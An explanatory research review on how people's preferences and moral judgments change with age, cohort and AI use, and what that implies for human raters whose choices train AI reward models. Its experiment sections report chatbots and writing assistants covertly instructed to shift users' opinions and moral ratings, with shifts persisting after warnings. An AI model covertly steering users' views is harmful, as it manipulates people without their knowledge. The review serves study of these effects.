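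Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used longer records to mount the main challenge to the settled view. The data covered 428 measures from six panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, some of which followed people for decades. Lersch's model gives each person a starting level and a personal slope, so one person can become slightly more religious every year while a neighbour becomes slightly less so. It fitted best for 297 measures, and the settled model fitted best for 112. Lersch concludes that people keep changing as they move through life, and that members of younger birth cohorts differ more from one another in how they change. However, the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences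 in Personal Culture*. At that pace, a person who kept moving in one direction for 40 years would end up less than a third of a standard deviation from the starting point.

Edelmann and colleagues argue that the dispute arose because each side had been counting the questions on which anyone changed, when the interesting matter is how much people changed. They combined the datasets from both sides into 609 items and used Lersch's model to divide the variation in the answers into stable differences between people, D, steady change within people, C, and fluctuation. Their measure is the share of the systematic variation that comes from change:

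ω = C / (C + D)

Across items, the median was 9.4%, half of the items fell between 5.3% and 13.9%, and the highest value was 26%. Views on gender roles and civil liberties were near the bottom of the range, while satisfaction with life and confidence in particular politicians were near the top. Fluctuation accounted for more than four times as much variation as steady change did, so when two of a person's answers differ, the most likely explanation is that the person has not changed.

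D includes every difference that existed when the panel began, so a low ω does not prove that views form in childhood. For someone who joined at 60, those differences could have arisen during four decades of adult life. Edelmann and colleagues point this out, and they also found that ω for a given question generally rises the longer a panel runs. People who change for ten years and then change back count as fluctuating. The longer panels do establish that adults' positions relative to one another seldom change much within ten or twenty years. In a revised abstract, Edelmann and colleagues say the field has converged on low rates of lasting change in adulthood.

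On more than 80% of the items in the GSS panels, change made up a smaller share of systematic variation among college graduates than among non-graduates. For whether people see themselves as liberal or conservative, the share was almost four times as large among non-graduates. The groups also differ in age, class and other ways, so college itself may not be the cause. Still, the highly educated people who supplied much of the preference data in published research may be unusually slow to change, and a developer who tracked only them could underestimate how much other adults were changing.

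### Taste in fiction and judgments about evidence

Surveys mostly cover politics, religion and family life, whereas raters spend much of their time judging prose. The closest long-run evidence on taste comes from novels. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. A computer program sorted their vocabulary into 200 "topics", groups of words that tend to occur together. Some topics correspond to subjects, such as farming or prison, and others to styles, such as informal diction. The study then compared how well the author's year of birth and the book's year of publication predicted each topic's prominence.

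Overall, year of birth accounted for 54.7% of the variation that time could explain, but the share varied widely by topic. It was 94% for words about horse-drawn transport, which fits the idea that writers kept returning to the world of their youth. It was 12% for words about cars and 5% for words about war, mainly the Second World War. On most topics, time explained only a few per cent of the differences between individual books, so the 54.7% is a share of a fairly small amount of variation. The estimate also depends on how the analysts handle the overlap between age, period and cohort. Leaving out age raised it to 56.5%, and a stricter test on books the model had not seen lowered it to 49.3%.

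Novelists did change as they got older, and more durably than the people in the GSS panels. Underwood and colleagues examined sets of three works by the same author and found that a model with lasting updates fitted best for 128 of the 200 topics, while the settled model fitted best for 57. The pace of change fell steeply with age. So a rater's taste in prose could be less settled than their views on civil liberties, particularly if the rater is young.

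Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, approached the question from a different direction, with 23,162 works of fiction from 1850 to 1940 and an equation from evolutionary biology. It accounts exactly for any change in a topic's average prominence, m, between one five-year period and the next:

R·Δm = i(m_new − m) − e(m_left − m) + r·d

R is the number of authors in the second period divided by the number in the first. The rates i, e and r are the numbers of newcomers, leavers and stayers, each divided by the number of original authors. The averages for newcomers and leavers are m_new and m_left, and d is the average change among stayers. Suppose four authors devote 10%, 10%, 10% and 30% of their words to war, an average of 15%. The fourth retires, the other three each rise to 14%, and two newcomers start at 20%. The newcomers contribute 0.5 × 5 = 2.5,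 the leaver contributes −0.25 × 15 = −3.75, and the stayers contribute 0.75 × 4 = 3. The total is 1.75, and dividing it by R = 1.25 gives a rise of 1.4 points, from 15% to 16.4%.

Across 200 topics, entrances had an average weight of 38.4%, exits 18.5% and individual change 43%. Entrances and exits together, or turnover, made up 56.9%, close to Underwood and colleagues' estimate, which they reached by other means. Again, the average combines two kinds of change. Writing about war surged between 1915 and 1920 mainly because established authors took up the subject. Stories of trappers and frontier life spread when a new group of writers, including Jack London, began to publish, and declined when those writers stopped. The method had to leave out authors who published in only one five-year period, so it probably understates the importance of turnover.

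Both studies measure what authors wrote and publishers accepted, so they are indirect evidence of what readers liked. Still, they make it harder to assume that taste simply follows current fashion. Sobchuk and Beheim suspect that the balance between learning and turnover depends on feedback. In an earlier study of an opening move in the board game Go, Beheim found that nearly all the change came from players learning and little came from turnover. Go players who stick to a bad opening lose games, while novelists can ignore poor reviews for decades. Sobchuk and Beheim predict that writers who publish online will adapt faster than the novelists of 1900 did, because they see at once how many people view and like their work. If they are right, raters who can run code and see it fail should revise their standards for code more readily than their standards for condolence letters.

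Research on how people judge evidence is even less direct. Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die. Sobchuk and Beheim review the research on this and find it mixed. The deaths of leading scientists have sometimes transformed their fields. But geologists accepted plate tectonics without waiting for a new generation, and older geologists were keener than younger ones, possibly because their secure jobs let them risk an unorthodox opinion. Scientists are trained to give up theories, though, so they are a poor guide to how the public decides what to believe. For the public, the only relevant panel data are measures of trust. Edelmann and colleagues estimate that steady change made up 16.4% of the systematic variation in confidence in the press, but 4.9% for religious leaders. Trust in a source of information can evidently change during adulthood, more than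 many moral and religious views do.

### Whether answers years apart mean the same thing

All these comparisons assume that a question measures the same thing each time. One threat to this assumption is *panel conditioning*, in which taking part in a survey changes a person's later answers. A first interview may prompt people to think about a subject and form a view, which would look like updating, or people may repeat their earlier answers to seem consistent, which would look like stability. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that the second effect explains their results, because people who were trying to be consistent would not have contradicted themselves so often. That argument works for the questions with erratic answers but is weaker for abortion and marijuana, where answers were steady. For those topics, they can only reply that conditioning would have to affect some questions and not others.

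The GSS panels allow a better test. In 2010 one panel was giving its third interview, another its second and another its first, so researchers could compare people who answered the same questions in the same year with different amounts of practice. A difference would point to conditioning, provided the people who dropped out were similar to those who stayed. A developer can make the same comparison by adding new raters of the same ages whenever earlier raters return.

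Small changes to a questionnaire can also look like social change. Smith examined the 36 largest shifts between consecutive GSS surveys up to 1991 and attributed ten of them to changes in measurement, mostly changes to the preceding questions. For this reason, the share of people who said that others can be trusted moved by 10.9 points between 1983 and 1984, a shift that would have taken a decade at the pace of a typical trend.

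The wording of a survey question can stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. The item with the highest φ in the GSS panels was confidence in the people running the executive branch. Its φ was 0.95 in the panel where the presidency passed from Bush to Obama between the first two waves, and 0.57 in the panel that ran entirely under Obama. The first figure was higher because people were judging a different president, not because they had become more changeable. Questions about trust in "AI chatbots" have the same problem, because the chatbots keep changing.

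Words can also change their meaning from one cohort to the next. Statisticians use the term *measurement invariance* for the condition that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. In its usual form, a person's answer is

answer = τ + λη + error

where η is the attitude, τ is the answer that someone with η = 0 would give, and λ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. Analysts can compare the averages of two cohorts only if τ and λ are the same in both. Suppose that five questions measure trust in AI and that younger people give higher answers to one of them, on whether chatbots are "friendly", than older people whose other four answers match theirs. The likely explanation is that "friendly" has a different τ for the young, perhaps because they use the word for software more freely. Analysts can detect this only by comparing questions with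 one another. If all five had shifted together, the data would look just like a real difference in trust.

To check how people use a rating scale, researchers can use *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions that everyone rates along with their own attitude. In a hypothetical survey, people born in 1960 and people born in 2015 both rate their trust in chatbots at 3 out of 5. They also rate the trust shown by two fictional users, one who checks every answer a chatbot gives and one who checks none. The older group rates these users at 2 and 4, so its own 3 falls between them. The younger group rates them at 4 and 5, so its own 3 is below even the user who checks everything. The younger group therefore trusts chatbots less, although the raw scores are equal. This correction works only if both groups picture the same behaviour when they read the descriptions and use the scale the same way for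 the fictional users as for themselves.

Preference data avoid part of this difficulty, since a rater who picks one of two answers does not use a scale. But instructions to raters contain words like "helpful" and "harmless", which could come to mean something else to people who grew up asking a machine for help. A survey researcher would treat such a shift as a measurement problem. For a developer, it would also affect the reward model, which learns from the raters' choices regardless of how they understood the words.

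### What settled views would mean for rater pools

In the earlier example of old and young raters who never change their views, answer A won 64% of comparisons when 80% of the raters were old. A developer who surveyed those same people in 2025, 2035 and 2045 would get 64% every time, as long as none of them dropped out. The developer might conclude that preferences are stable and the earlier data still good, even though A's share in the whole population could have fallen to 46%.

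Developers can detect cohort replacement only if they keep recruiting people who were too young for the last round. Even then, developers whose rater pools start at 18 may see a new cohort's standards only after those standards have formed. Adults showed no sign of updating on most of the GSS items on gender, race and civil liberties, which suggests that many people had formed their views before they were old enough for the survey. Kiley and Vaisey call for more panels of children and adolescents for this reason, as do Edelmann and colleagues.

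A developer needs at least three survey rounds to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, because the test depends on whether people who switched answers in the second round keep their new answer in the third. PRISM has had only two rounds, in 2023 and 2025.

Attitudes toward AI could also change more like attitudes toward gay rights than like attitudes toward marijuana. AI is prominent, people's experience of it is recent, and the systems they are judging keep changing. In the GSS panels, people updated their views more on issues with these features. Adults of every age might therefore revise their views of chatbots within a few years, and returning to the same raters would pick up much of the change. The evidence gives more reason to expect this for trust in AI, which experience can correct, than for moral judgments about what an answer should say. A developer can track both kinds of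 change by having returning raters and a fresh, age-balanced sample judge the same pairs of answers in each round. Changes in the returning raters' judgments measure how far people have changed their minds. Once practice effects have been ruled out, a growing gap between the two groups measures how far new cohorts have moved the population away from the returning raters.

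## Experiments on whether talking or writing with AI changes people's judgments

Experiments can show that AI changed people's views, whereas surveys that follow people for years can show only that their views changed. Researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or go without one, so the groups start out alike on average in age, birth year and everything else. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, AI is the likely cause. The weakness of these experiments is that they are short, with most lasting about an hour and few following anyone for more than two weeks.

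### Writing with a biased assistant

Much of this research goes back to an experiment on autocomplete. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how their text might continue. The researchers had secretly set it to suggest text arguing that social media was either good or bad for society. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

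Psychologists usually express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In the survey, d was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. A d of 0.2 puts the average person in one group at about the 58th percentile of the other. The effect on the posts was more than twice as large (d = 0.5), which suggests that people wrote some things they did not come to believe. Haste was part of the reason, since people who finished quickly wrote the posts that leaned furthest towards the assistant's side.

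Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, in case asking beforehand made people feel bound to defend their opinions. These recalled opinions also leaned towards the assistant's side, by a small amount (14% of a standard deviation). This means that some people whose views shift may sincerely report that they always held their new view, so asking raters whether AI has changed their views is a poor way to detect a change.

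*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all. In the first, which Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. A third group saw the assistant's arguments as a list before writing unaided, and their views shifted less, so new information cannot explain the whole effect. About 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, but their views shifted too. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so this group probably shifted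 despite leaning against the assistant's position from the start.

The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant shifted towards its side, while those without it did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, a member of the team, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people with an assistant found its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The warnings may have failed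 because people who knew about the bias still could not see it in the suggestions, and so did not know what to correct.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how AI suggestions influence writers. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 others. Suggestions tended to arrive before writers had worked out what they thought, and writers then spent their effort deciding whether they agreed with them instead of searching their own memory for something to say. Topics the assistant raised appeared in the final essays even after the analysis accounted for suggested text that writers had accepted directly, yet the writers felt fully in control. This matters more for contractors who write example answers for training than for raters, who mostly read and choose between answers.

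The researchers made all these assistants take one side, and none of the experiments checked whether people still held their new opinions weeks later.

### Moral judgments after two weeks

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, retested their participants after two weeks. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, were 23 years old on average. They rated eight everyday wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and had hidden instructions to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.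 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios once more 14 to 16 days later.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The sample is small, with only 26 people in the middle row. A bigger problem is that the chatbot tried to lower people's ratings if they started above 5 and raise them if they started below 5, so it always pushed towards the other side of the midpoint. Extreme answers also drift in that direction on their own, an effect called regression to the mean.

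Suppose someone's settled view of a scenario is 6, but on any given day they are equally likely to answer 4 or 8. The chatbot argues for leniency if they say 8 and for strictness if they say 4. Even if they ignore it, their answer two weeks later will average 6 in both cases, so the chatbot will seem to have moved them two points in the direction it argued for. This drift isn't visible in the bottom row of the table, because that row combines high and low first ratings, which drift in opposite directions and cancel out.

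Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the unrelated-chat scenarios into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below. Straight after the conversation, ratings had changed only in the scenarios that the chatbot discussed, which is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. By the follow-up, however, the high ratings in the unrelated-chat scenarios had also fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered had not changed. Teng and colleagues took this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed during the two weeks. Their check leaves out the decisive comparison, between the first and last ratings of scenarios that started equally high, with and without persuasion. Their claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks is therefore doubtful, and some of the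 shift that remained may be ordinary drift.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this flaw in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* by randomly assigning 124 people to one of two chatbots, so regression to the mean would affect both groups alike. They built both chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from overall consequences (utilitarianism). Participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

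In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a greater good. In the other ten, a similar act does not, so both moral theories reject it. The researchers turned each person's verdicts into two scores:

U = R_c − R_i and D = R_i / (1 − U)

R_i is the share of harmful acts that the person rejects when the act would bring a greater good, and R_c is the share they reject when it would not. U is the utilitarian score and D is the deontological score. Someone who rejects five of ten harmful acts that would bring a greater good, and nine of ten that would not, has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83. If they talk with the utilitarian chatbot and then reject only three of the ten acts that would bring a greater good, U rises by half to 0.6 and D falls to 0.75.

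Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one, with each group leaning toward its chatbot's position. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The gaps had therefore narrowed by 41% and 26%, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. If the gaps kept narrowing at the same rates, they would halve every three to five weeks and be negligible within a year. Fading often slows down, so this is not a forecast, but an effect that is still clear after two weeks may not last for years.

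A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect carried over to new questions. After the dilemmas, participants said whether they would support 11 new policies, from mandatory vaccination to abortion freedom. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores and, through them, lowered intentions to vote for all 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. This is weaker evidence of carry-over than it seems, because the indirect effect is calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on the score by the association between the score and the policy view. People who already had strong moral rules may have disliked these policies anyway, in which case the product would be negative even if the chatbot had changed nobody's view of a policy. Participants also answered the policy questions in the same session, so the experiment cannot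 show that any carry-over lasts.

### A shift that faded within the same session

Both of these studies used chatbots instructed to steer people, but Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots instructed not to. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as an 18-year-old who wants to become a personal trainer while his stepfather wants him to study law. Each person advised on three dilemmas. Before writing about the second, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think and never to recommend an action or promote a value. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

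After each piece of advice, people filled in a questionnaire about their values, with different questions every time. The main score was the weight a person gave to values such as ambition and independence minus the weight they gave to values such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with reading the summary, talking with a chatbot raised this score by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. People mainly rated their own success as more important, and their reported concern for others did not fall much.

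One dilemma later, the chatbot groups differed from the comparison group by between −0.06 and +0.08. The median session lasted 29 minutes, so the shift disappeared within minutes. About a third of the narrowing came from the comparison group's score, which kept rising slowly, and the rest came from the chatbot groups moving back. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

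### Explaining the conflict

Effects should fade more after two weeks than after a few minutes, so timing can't explain the opposite result. The explanation must lie in the tasks people did in the experiments.

| | Did the AI steer people? | What people judged | Questions at follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | Particular acts | The same | A shift after two weeks, perhaps partly drift |
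| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | Particular dilemmas | The same | 59% and 74% of the gap after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | General values | New | Close to nothing after minutes |

Steering affects how many people change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or stayed balanced. Opinions changed in 59% of cases with the opposing chatbot and 31% with the balanced one. The study counted only changes within the conversation and did not measure how long they lasted. Steering alone does not seem to make a shift last. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a covertly persuasive assistant, using weekly surveys about a universal basic income, a guaranteed monthly payment to every American. The effect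 was small. People may hold firmer views on government payments than on a stranger's bad manners, but the result counts against the idea that steady pressure from an AI system must eventually change people's views.

Perhaps changes in verdicts on specific cases last, while changes in general values fade. This would fit a result from Teng and colleagues, who asked participants to rate both how immoral each act was and how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. The chatbot had no instructions to influence the punishment ratings. Overall, these shifted a little straight after the conversation and showed no reliable difference two weeks later. If five minutes of argument had changed people's moral values, their answers to a second question about the same act should have changed too. Lyu and colleagues call their two scores moral inclinations, which sounds general, but they calculate them from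 verdicts on 20 particular cases.

The most important difference is probably whether the follow-up reused the same questions. People who argued about a dilemma for several minutes may remember their conclusion and repeat it two weeks later without having changed how they think about anything else. Rahman and colleagues gave people new dilemmas and new questions, so remembering an earlier conclusion would not have helped. Memory could therefore explain all three results, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. A direct test would have people discuss ten dilemmas with a steering or a non-steering chatbot, then return after two weeks to judge those ten and ten new ones that involve the same principles. If judgments shifted only on the old dilemmas, that would suggest people were remembering their conclusions. A shift on both sets would suggest that their principles had changed.

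Raters mostly judge prompts and answers they have not seen before, so in this respect their work resembles the experiment in which the shift faded. Brief shifts can still distort preference data, because in studies like the one by Petrova and colleagues, people talk with chatbots and then immediately choose between them. A change in priorities that lasts ten minutes is strongest when they choose, and the reward model will be trained on that choice as if it were their considered preference.

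### Choosing text one partly objects to

People's choices can also conflict with standards that have not changed. In the main experiment of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinion on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points, or only their rating of the proposal. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their view, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

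About 10,000 readers judged what the writers were like without knowing where the paragraphs came from. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 9.5 points clearer and 7.8 points more confident, but also 4.5 points more extreme. Writers welcomed seeming clearer, but when asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their politics look more extreme, they gave an average rating of 35 out of 100. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about these distortions did not change how often people chose the AI version.

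Röttger and colleagues then used the readers' ratings to train two reward models. Unlike the reward models described earlier, these predicted the political stance readers would see in a paragraph, not how much anyone would like it. The system wrote several versions and picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI version less often, in 48.8% of cases instead of 58.9%. Readers tend to see confident, clear paragraphs as more extreme, so the less extreme versions also lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked.

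A choice between two texts records only the balance of what a person likes and dislikes in each. If a developer trained a model on these writers' choices, it would learn to exaggerate their politics, which most of them say they do not want. The consequences also reach other people. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that distorted the writer most and close to zero for those that distorted least. Preference data can therefore favour a style that in turn influences the public, even if no one sets out to persuade. (Whether training gives a model an incentive to influence its users is a separate matter.)

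### How a standard moves when the examples change

AI assistance also made the paragraphs more alike. On 22 of the 29 qualities readers judged, the AI versions varied less than the human ones. People who read mostly AI-assisted text will see fewer hesitant or muddled paragraphs than earlier readers did, and this could change what they count as hesitant or muddled.

The best evidence for such a change comes from experiments without any AI. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some people, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while people who saw a constant mix did not. Neither warning people about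 the change nor paying them to be consistent stopped the effect. When blue dots became more common instead, people applied the word more narrowly. People also broadened their judgments of which faces looked threatening and which research proposals were unethical when clear examples became rare. As clearly unethical proposals disappeared, for example, people rejected borderline ones that they would have accepted before.

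By the end, these participants were using the word "unethical" for milder cases. Nobody had argued with them, and nothing suggests that they had come to care more about ethics.

Something similar could happen to a rater. Suppose a rater scores the rudeness of answers from 0 to 10 and considers an answer rude if it scores more than 3 points above the recent average. In 2025 the average is 4, so anything above 7 counts as rude. By 2035 chatbots have become more polite and the average is 1, so anything above 4 counts. The rater compares a very useful answer with a rudeness of 5 and a duller one with a rudeness of 2. In 2025 neither counts as rude, and the rater picks the useful one. In 2035 the useful one counts as rude, and the rater may pick the duller one. The rater's preference may therefore reverse even though the answers and the rater's dislike of rudeness haven't changed. If raters only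 had to say which answer was ruder, the change would make no difference, because the order stays the same. Moving standards do the most damage when raters have to decide whether an answer meets a threshold, such as "harmful" or "inaccurate".

How raters' judgments change depends on what AI makes common. Raters should become stricter about mild rudeness if AI makes abusive answers rare, and more tolerant of overconfidence if it makes overconfident prose common. People may also copy the judgments of AI systems directly. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased.

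Adults in the experiments on prevalence-induced change, which used dots, faces and proposals, adjusted their standards within a single session. If older and younger people read the same AI-written text every day, their standards should therefore move together. This would be a period effect, though it is easy to mistake for a generational one. A lasting difference between birth cohorts would require something more, such as the first examples people meet in childhood influencing their standards more than later ones throughout life. Mannheim's idea of fresh contact implies that early examples have this influence, but these experiments did not test it.

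### From one conversation to a generation

Even a large, well-measured effect in these experiments would not show that growing up with AI permanently changes people's judgments, partly because two weeks is a short time.

Random assignment measures the effect of one more conversation with AI, not the effect of living with it. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment had already been using generative AI for more than two years on average. As in the example of the two school districts, a change that had already reached everyone would appear in both groups, so the experiment would miss it. An experiment could also find a strong effect that rarely occurs outside the laboratory, because few chatbots in ordinary use are instructed to push moral ratings across a midpoint.

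Small shifts might build up over thousands of conversations, but only if they mostly point the same way and do not fade in between. Suppose that each weekly conversation moves someone by s and that a fraction f of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. The shift just after a conversation then levels off at

s / f

With s = 0.2 and f = 0.25, the shift reaches 0.72 standard deviations after eight weeks and levels off at 0.8. If everything fades between conversations (f = 1), it never exceeds 0.2. The small effect after eight weeks of covert persuasion looks more like the f = 1 case, although views on basic income may not be typical. In both cases the shift fades when the conversations stop. A cohort that used AI more than its elders throughout life could still differ from them for decades, but because of its current habits rather than its childhood. People of any age who took up the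 same habits would shift in the same way.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal ambition, which is the best evidence here that ordinary use could push a whole population in one direction. This would produce a cohort effect only if the push were stronger or lasted longer in people who start using AI young. These experiments can't be used to test this, because none of them compared children with adults. The average participant was 23 in the study by Teng and colleagues, 32 in the three-wave study by Lyu and colleagues and 38 in the one by Jakesch and colleagues. Researchers also can't assume that young people are more easily influenced, because in the American panels, people under 30 made more lasting changes than older people on only a minority of questions.

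Children also pick up standards from parents, teachers and friends, who use AI themselves. Those influences reach the treatment and control groups alike, so an experiment with individual users would miss them, however long it ran.

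## What observation shows about people who grow up with AI

Researchers cannot run a randomised trial of a whole childhood, so the evidence about young people who already live with AI comes from surveys, recordings of speech and logs of conversations. Unlike the experiments, these cover months or years of ordinary use. However, it is hard to tell from them how AI affects people, because heavy users already differed from other people in many ways before they started using it.

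### How early and how much

Chatbot use is close to universal among the teenagers in some surveys. Saferinternet.at's *AI chatbots as everyday companions for young people* (2026), an Austrian online survey of 500 people aged 11 to 17 in October 2025, found that 94% used chatbots, 24% daily and 42% several times a week. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France at the end of 2025. It included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, so it can't show how common use is.

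| Share of teenage chatbot users who | US | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| use a chatbot daily | 36% | 46% | 20% |
| often use one to search for answers | 67% | 82% | 70% |
| often use one for company | 30% | 34% | 13% |
| often check its claims against other sources | 44% | 50% | 26% |
| feel less creative when using AI | 45% | 33% | 37% |

Teenagers everywhere use AI mainly to look things up, but some also have it do their schoolwork. In Brazil, 46% often had a chatbot complete an entire assignment, as did about a third in the US and a quarter in France. They usually did this because they didn't know how to do the work, not because they had no time or didn't care.

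Few of these teenagers have used chatbots throughout their childhood. The 13-year-olds were about 10 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the 17-year-olds were about 14. Only 47% of the American users had been using chatbots for a year or more. Even the youngest people in the Austrian survey were about 8 when ChatGPT came out, old enough to have learned to read without a chatbot.

Adults in their thirties and forties are also catching up with younger adults in chatbot use. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 66% of people aged 18 to 29 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49. Two years earlier the figures were 55% and 41%, though Pew had worded the question slightly differently. Daily use is now about as common among people aged 30 to 49 (34%) as among those aged 18 to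 29 (31%). Age is therefore a poor stand-in for exposure to AI among adults under 50. Young adults still differ in how early in life their exposure began and, to some extent, in what they use chatbots for. Among adults under 30, 20% turn to chatbots for emotional support, compared with 13% of people aged 30 to 49 and 4% of those aged 50 to 64.

### More use and less hope

So far, young Americans do not generally approve of AI, even though they are growing up with it.

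| Age (Pew, 2026) | Use chatbots | Expect AI to harm society | Expect AI to benefit society | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

The age groups differ almost entirely in how many people are pessimistic about AI. Few people of any age expect it to do society more good than harm over the next 20 years (14% of the youngest adults and 15% of the oldest). Older people are more often unsure.

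Pew also asked whether chatbots help or hurt people's creativity. Among all adults under 30, 20% said they hurt it, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over, but most of the older group don't use chatbots. Dividing each figure by the share of that group who use chatbots gives a fairer comparison. About 30% of users under 30 think chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 23% of users aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of those 65 and over. Selection could explain some of the remaining gap, because the fewer than a quarter of older people who use chatbots are probably the keenest of their generation, while the two thirds of young adults who use them include less enthusiastic people.

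The gap in this single survey could be a cohort effect, or it could be an age effect if people with careers ahead of them always worry more about new technology.

Young Americans' feelings about AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026 and compared them with a similar sample from 2025. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share who said AI made them feel excited fell from 36% to 22% and the share who felt hopeful from 27% to 18%, while the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. How often they used AI barely changed. The margin of error in the 2026 survey was 3.6 points, or about 5 points for a difference between two such surveys, so the fall in excitement is too large to be sampling noise.

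The drop in excitement about AI is also too fast to be cohort replacement. The age range 14 to 29 contains 16 birth years, and only one left and one joined between the surveys. Even if every 29-year-old who left had been excited about AI and no 14-year-old who joined was, the share who were excited would have fallen by only about 6 points. Ageing doesn't explain the drop either, because Gallup compared the same range of ages in both years. Most of it must be a period effect. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski suggested to Axios that the anger may come from AI's effect on entry-level jobs. That would also explain, without reference to childhood, why young people are gloomier than older people. Many people in this sample were already adults when chatbots arrived, and the oldest were about 26.

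A bad job market for graduates in 2026 could leave them with a lasting distrust of AI, much as the Depression had lasting effects on Americans who came of age during it. Only later surveys of people born in the same years can show whether this happens.

In the Gallup data, 44% of daily users were excited about AI, compared with 4% of people who never used it. People who like AI use it more, so this gap can make it look as if wider use would make young people more excited even when it wouldn't. Daily users were 18 points less excited than daily users had been a year earlier, which fits with the possibility that people can like AI less over time as they use it.

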